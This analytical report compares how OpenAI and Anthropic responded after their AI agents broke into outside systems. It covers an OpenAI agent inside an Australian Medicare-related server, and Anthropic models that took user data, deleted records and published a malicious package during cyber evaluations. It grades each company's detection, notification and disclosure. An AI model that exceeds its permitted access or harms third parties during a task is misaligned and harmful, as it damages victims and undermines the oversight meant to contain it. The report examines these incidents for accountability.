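| 6 October | Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, testifies to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney |

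OpenAI found the breach 54 days after it happened, during the review it began after the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI then took at least another 29 days to warn the agency.

The government caused some of the later delay. OpenAI's email sat unread for almost 36 hours, and another week passed before the prime minister's office heard about it. But OpenAI had sent the email to an inbox meant for security tips from the public and described the problem as a "security vulnerability", as a stranger who had spotted a flaw might. The agency's staff started by checking whether the vulnerability was real, and they might have moved faster if OpenAI had said in the subject line that an AI agent had already been inside their server.

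### OpenAI's reasons for the delay

Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI's response "was not good enough". He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to deal with their technical counterparts, as KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports. Their view of the breach explains why the email went to a security inbox rather than to a minister, but it doesn't explain the 29 days.

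OpenAI could have sent the agency a short preliminary warning in August and followed it up, as Nelson and colleagues recommend. Its wish for more facts is still understandable. It was searching an enormous volume of records, and by October it had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. Many mistaken warnings would have wasted those organisations' time.

Kwon said the company had learned from "the novelty of this situation" that it should notify people even with partial information. It had already done so in July, when it contacted Hugging Face the day it found the stolen credentials. A victim that hasn't noticed an intrusion needs the warning more, but notifying the Australian agency may have seemed less urgent because the intrusion was two months old and nobody there had raised an alarm.

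The warning was also inaccurate, despite the extra time. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. In its public statement of 28 September, which IT-Online reproduces at length, the company listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in between. But the notice was falsely reassuring about credentials, which are among the first things a victim needs to know about because it can change them.

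OpenAI says it now notifies affected organisations immediately. Kwon told the inquiry that, the previous week, it had alerted the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours. This is early evidence that the new rule works, but it is only one case, reported by the company itself. KBC doesn't make clear whether the agent had broken in that week or OpenAI had found an older breach. If the breach was new, it would count against the safeguards meant to keep agents out of other people's systems, even though notification had improved.

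### The two responses compared

| Criterion | Anthropic's evaluation breaches | OpenAI's Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Not met: about three months for the April breach, seven for January's | Not met: 54 days |
| Escalation | Met: tests stopped on the first day of the review | Unknown: when senior managers heard |
| Deliberation | Unknown: no published record of options or objections | Unknown: reasons given later, but no record from the time |
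| Containment | Met: all cyber evaluations stopped | Unknown: whether similar research tasks continued after the discovery |
| Notification | Met: three days for the first breaches | Not met: at least 29 days, and wrong about credentials |
| Investigation | Unknown: how the misunderstanding with Irregular arose | Unknown: who held back the warning, and why |
| Disclosure | Met: full account, with an open correction | Met: detailed account, after Albanese's announcement |
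| Correction | Unknown: no outside check | Unknown: one reported success |
| Score | 50–87.5% | 12.5–75% |

Some of these grades are close calls. Anthropic let a weekend pass before it contacted the organisations, which is slow if someone's credentials are exposed, and it hasn't given a date for its notice about the January breach. OpenAI passes on disclosure because in its statement it named the affected agencies, described what the models had taken and admitted that its response was poor. A stricter evaluator might fail it because the public heard about the breach from Albanese first. But the released messages show government staff were worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready, so OpenAI might have gone public without him.

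The difference in detection times matters less than it seems to, because both companies found their breaches by searching old records after the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI's delay was shorter mainly because its agent entered the portal only about a month before that intrusion. If the agent had entered in January, OpenAI would probably have taken about as long as Anthropic did.

Nearly everything known about Anthropic's response comes from Anthropic. In OpenAI's case, outsiders have government emails, the notice and an executive's answers to politicians, and these exposed the mistake about credentials. Comparable documents might reveal similar mistakes at Anthropic, so its grades for escalation and notification are less certain than they look.

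### When the weights decide the ranking

Anthropic does at least as well as OpenAI on every criterion that outsiders can judge for both companies. But with all criteria weighted equally, OpenAI could still come out ahead if most of its unknowns turned out well and Anthropic's turned out badly.

An organisation that might be the next victim will care most about notification. If it gives notification triple weight, Anthropic's lowest possible score and OpenAI's highest are both 60%. If it gives notification quadruple weight, Anthropic scores between 64% and 91% and OpenAI between 9% and 55%, so Anthropic ranks higher whatever the missing evidence shows.

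A regulator that cares most about preventing the next breach might count correction four times instead. Anthropic's range then becomes 36–91% and OpenAI's 9–82%, and these overlap too much to rank the two companies. The regulator would do better to wait for METR's report and ask OpenAI for the dates in the New South Wales case.

### How severity and candour could mislead

The damage in both cases was done before either company knew about it, but each could still affect how long the victims remained unaware, and OpenAI did much worse on that. Someone who judged the responses by the harm done would probably still prefer OpenAI's, because its agent took internal files and aggregate statistics, and no patient records as far as anyone knows. Anthropic's models took a company's user data and deleted records, and a malicious software package that one of them published ran on 15 real systems.

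Judging by public reaction would have led to the opposite conclusion, partly for reasons unrelated to OpenAI's response. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that the breach dominated the headlines in Australia, where Medicare is a prized institution. An equally late warning to a parcel company would probably have drawn far less anger.

OpenAI's candour is harder to judge. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have come to light if the company hadn't emailed the agency. OpenAI therefore told the victim when it had a real chance of keeping the breach secret, which is better evidence of honesty than its disclosure about Hugging Face.

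But OpenAI's later openness could make the whole response look better than it was. Albanese had said he was deeply disappointed by the delay. After OpenAI published *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), he welcomed how constructive and open the company had been, according to Mediafax's *Compania OpenAI și-a cerut scuze public*. Anyone who started following the story that week would have seen an apology, then an executive flying in to take the blame and offering to support mandatory reporting. None of that helped Services Australia in August, when it could have been changing its credentials.

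Anthropic's candour created a different risk. Readers in July had good reason to trust the company because it had voluntarily disclosed three breaches, published unflattering details and invited METR in. That trust might also have led them to accept its view that the main problem was a badly configured test, a view Anthropic abandoned six weeks later.
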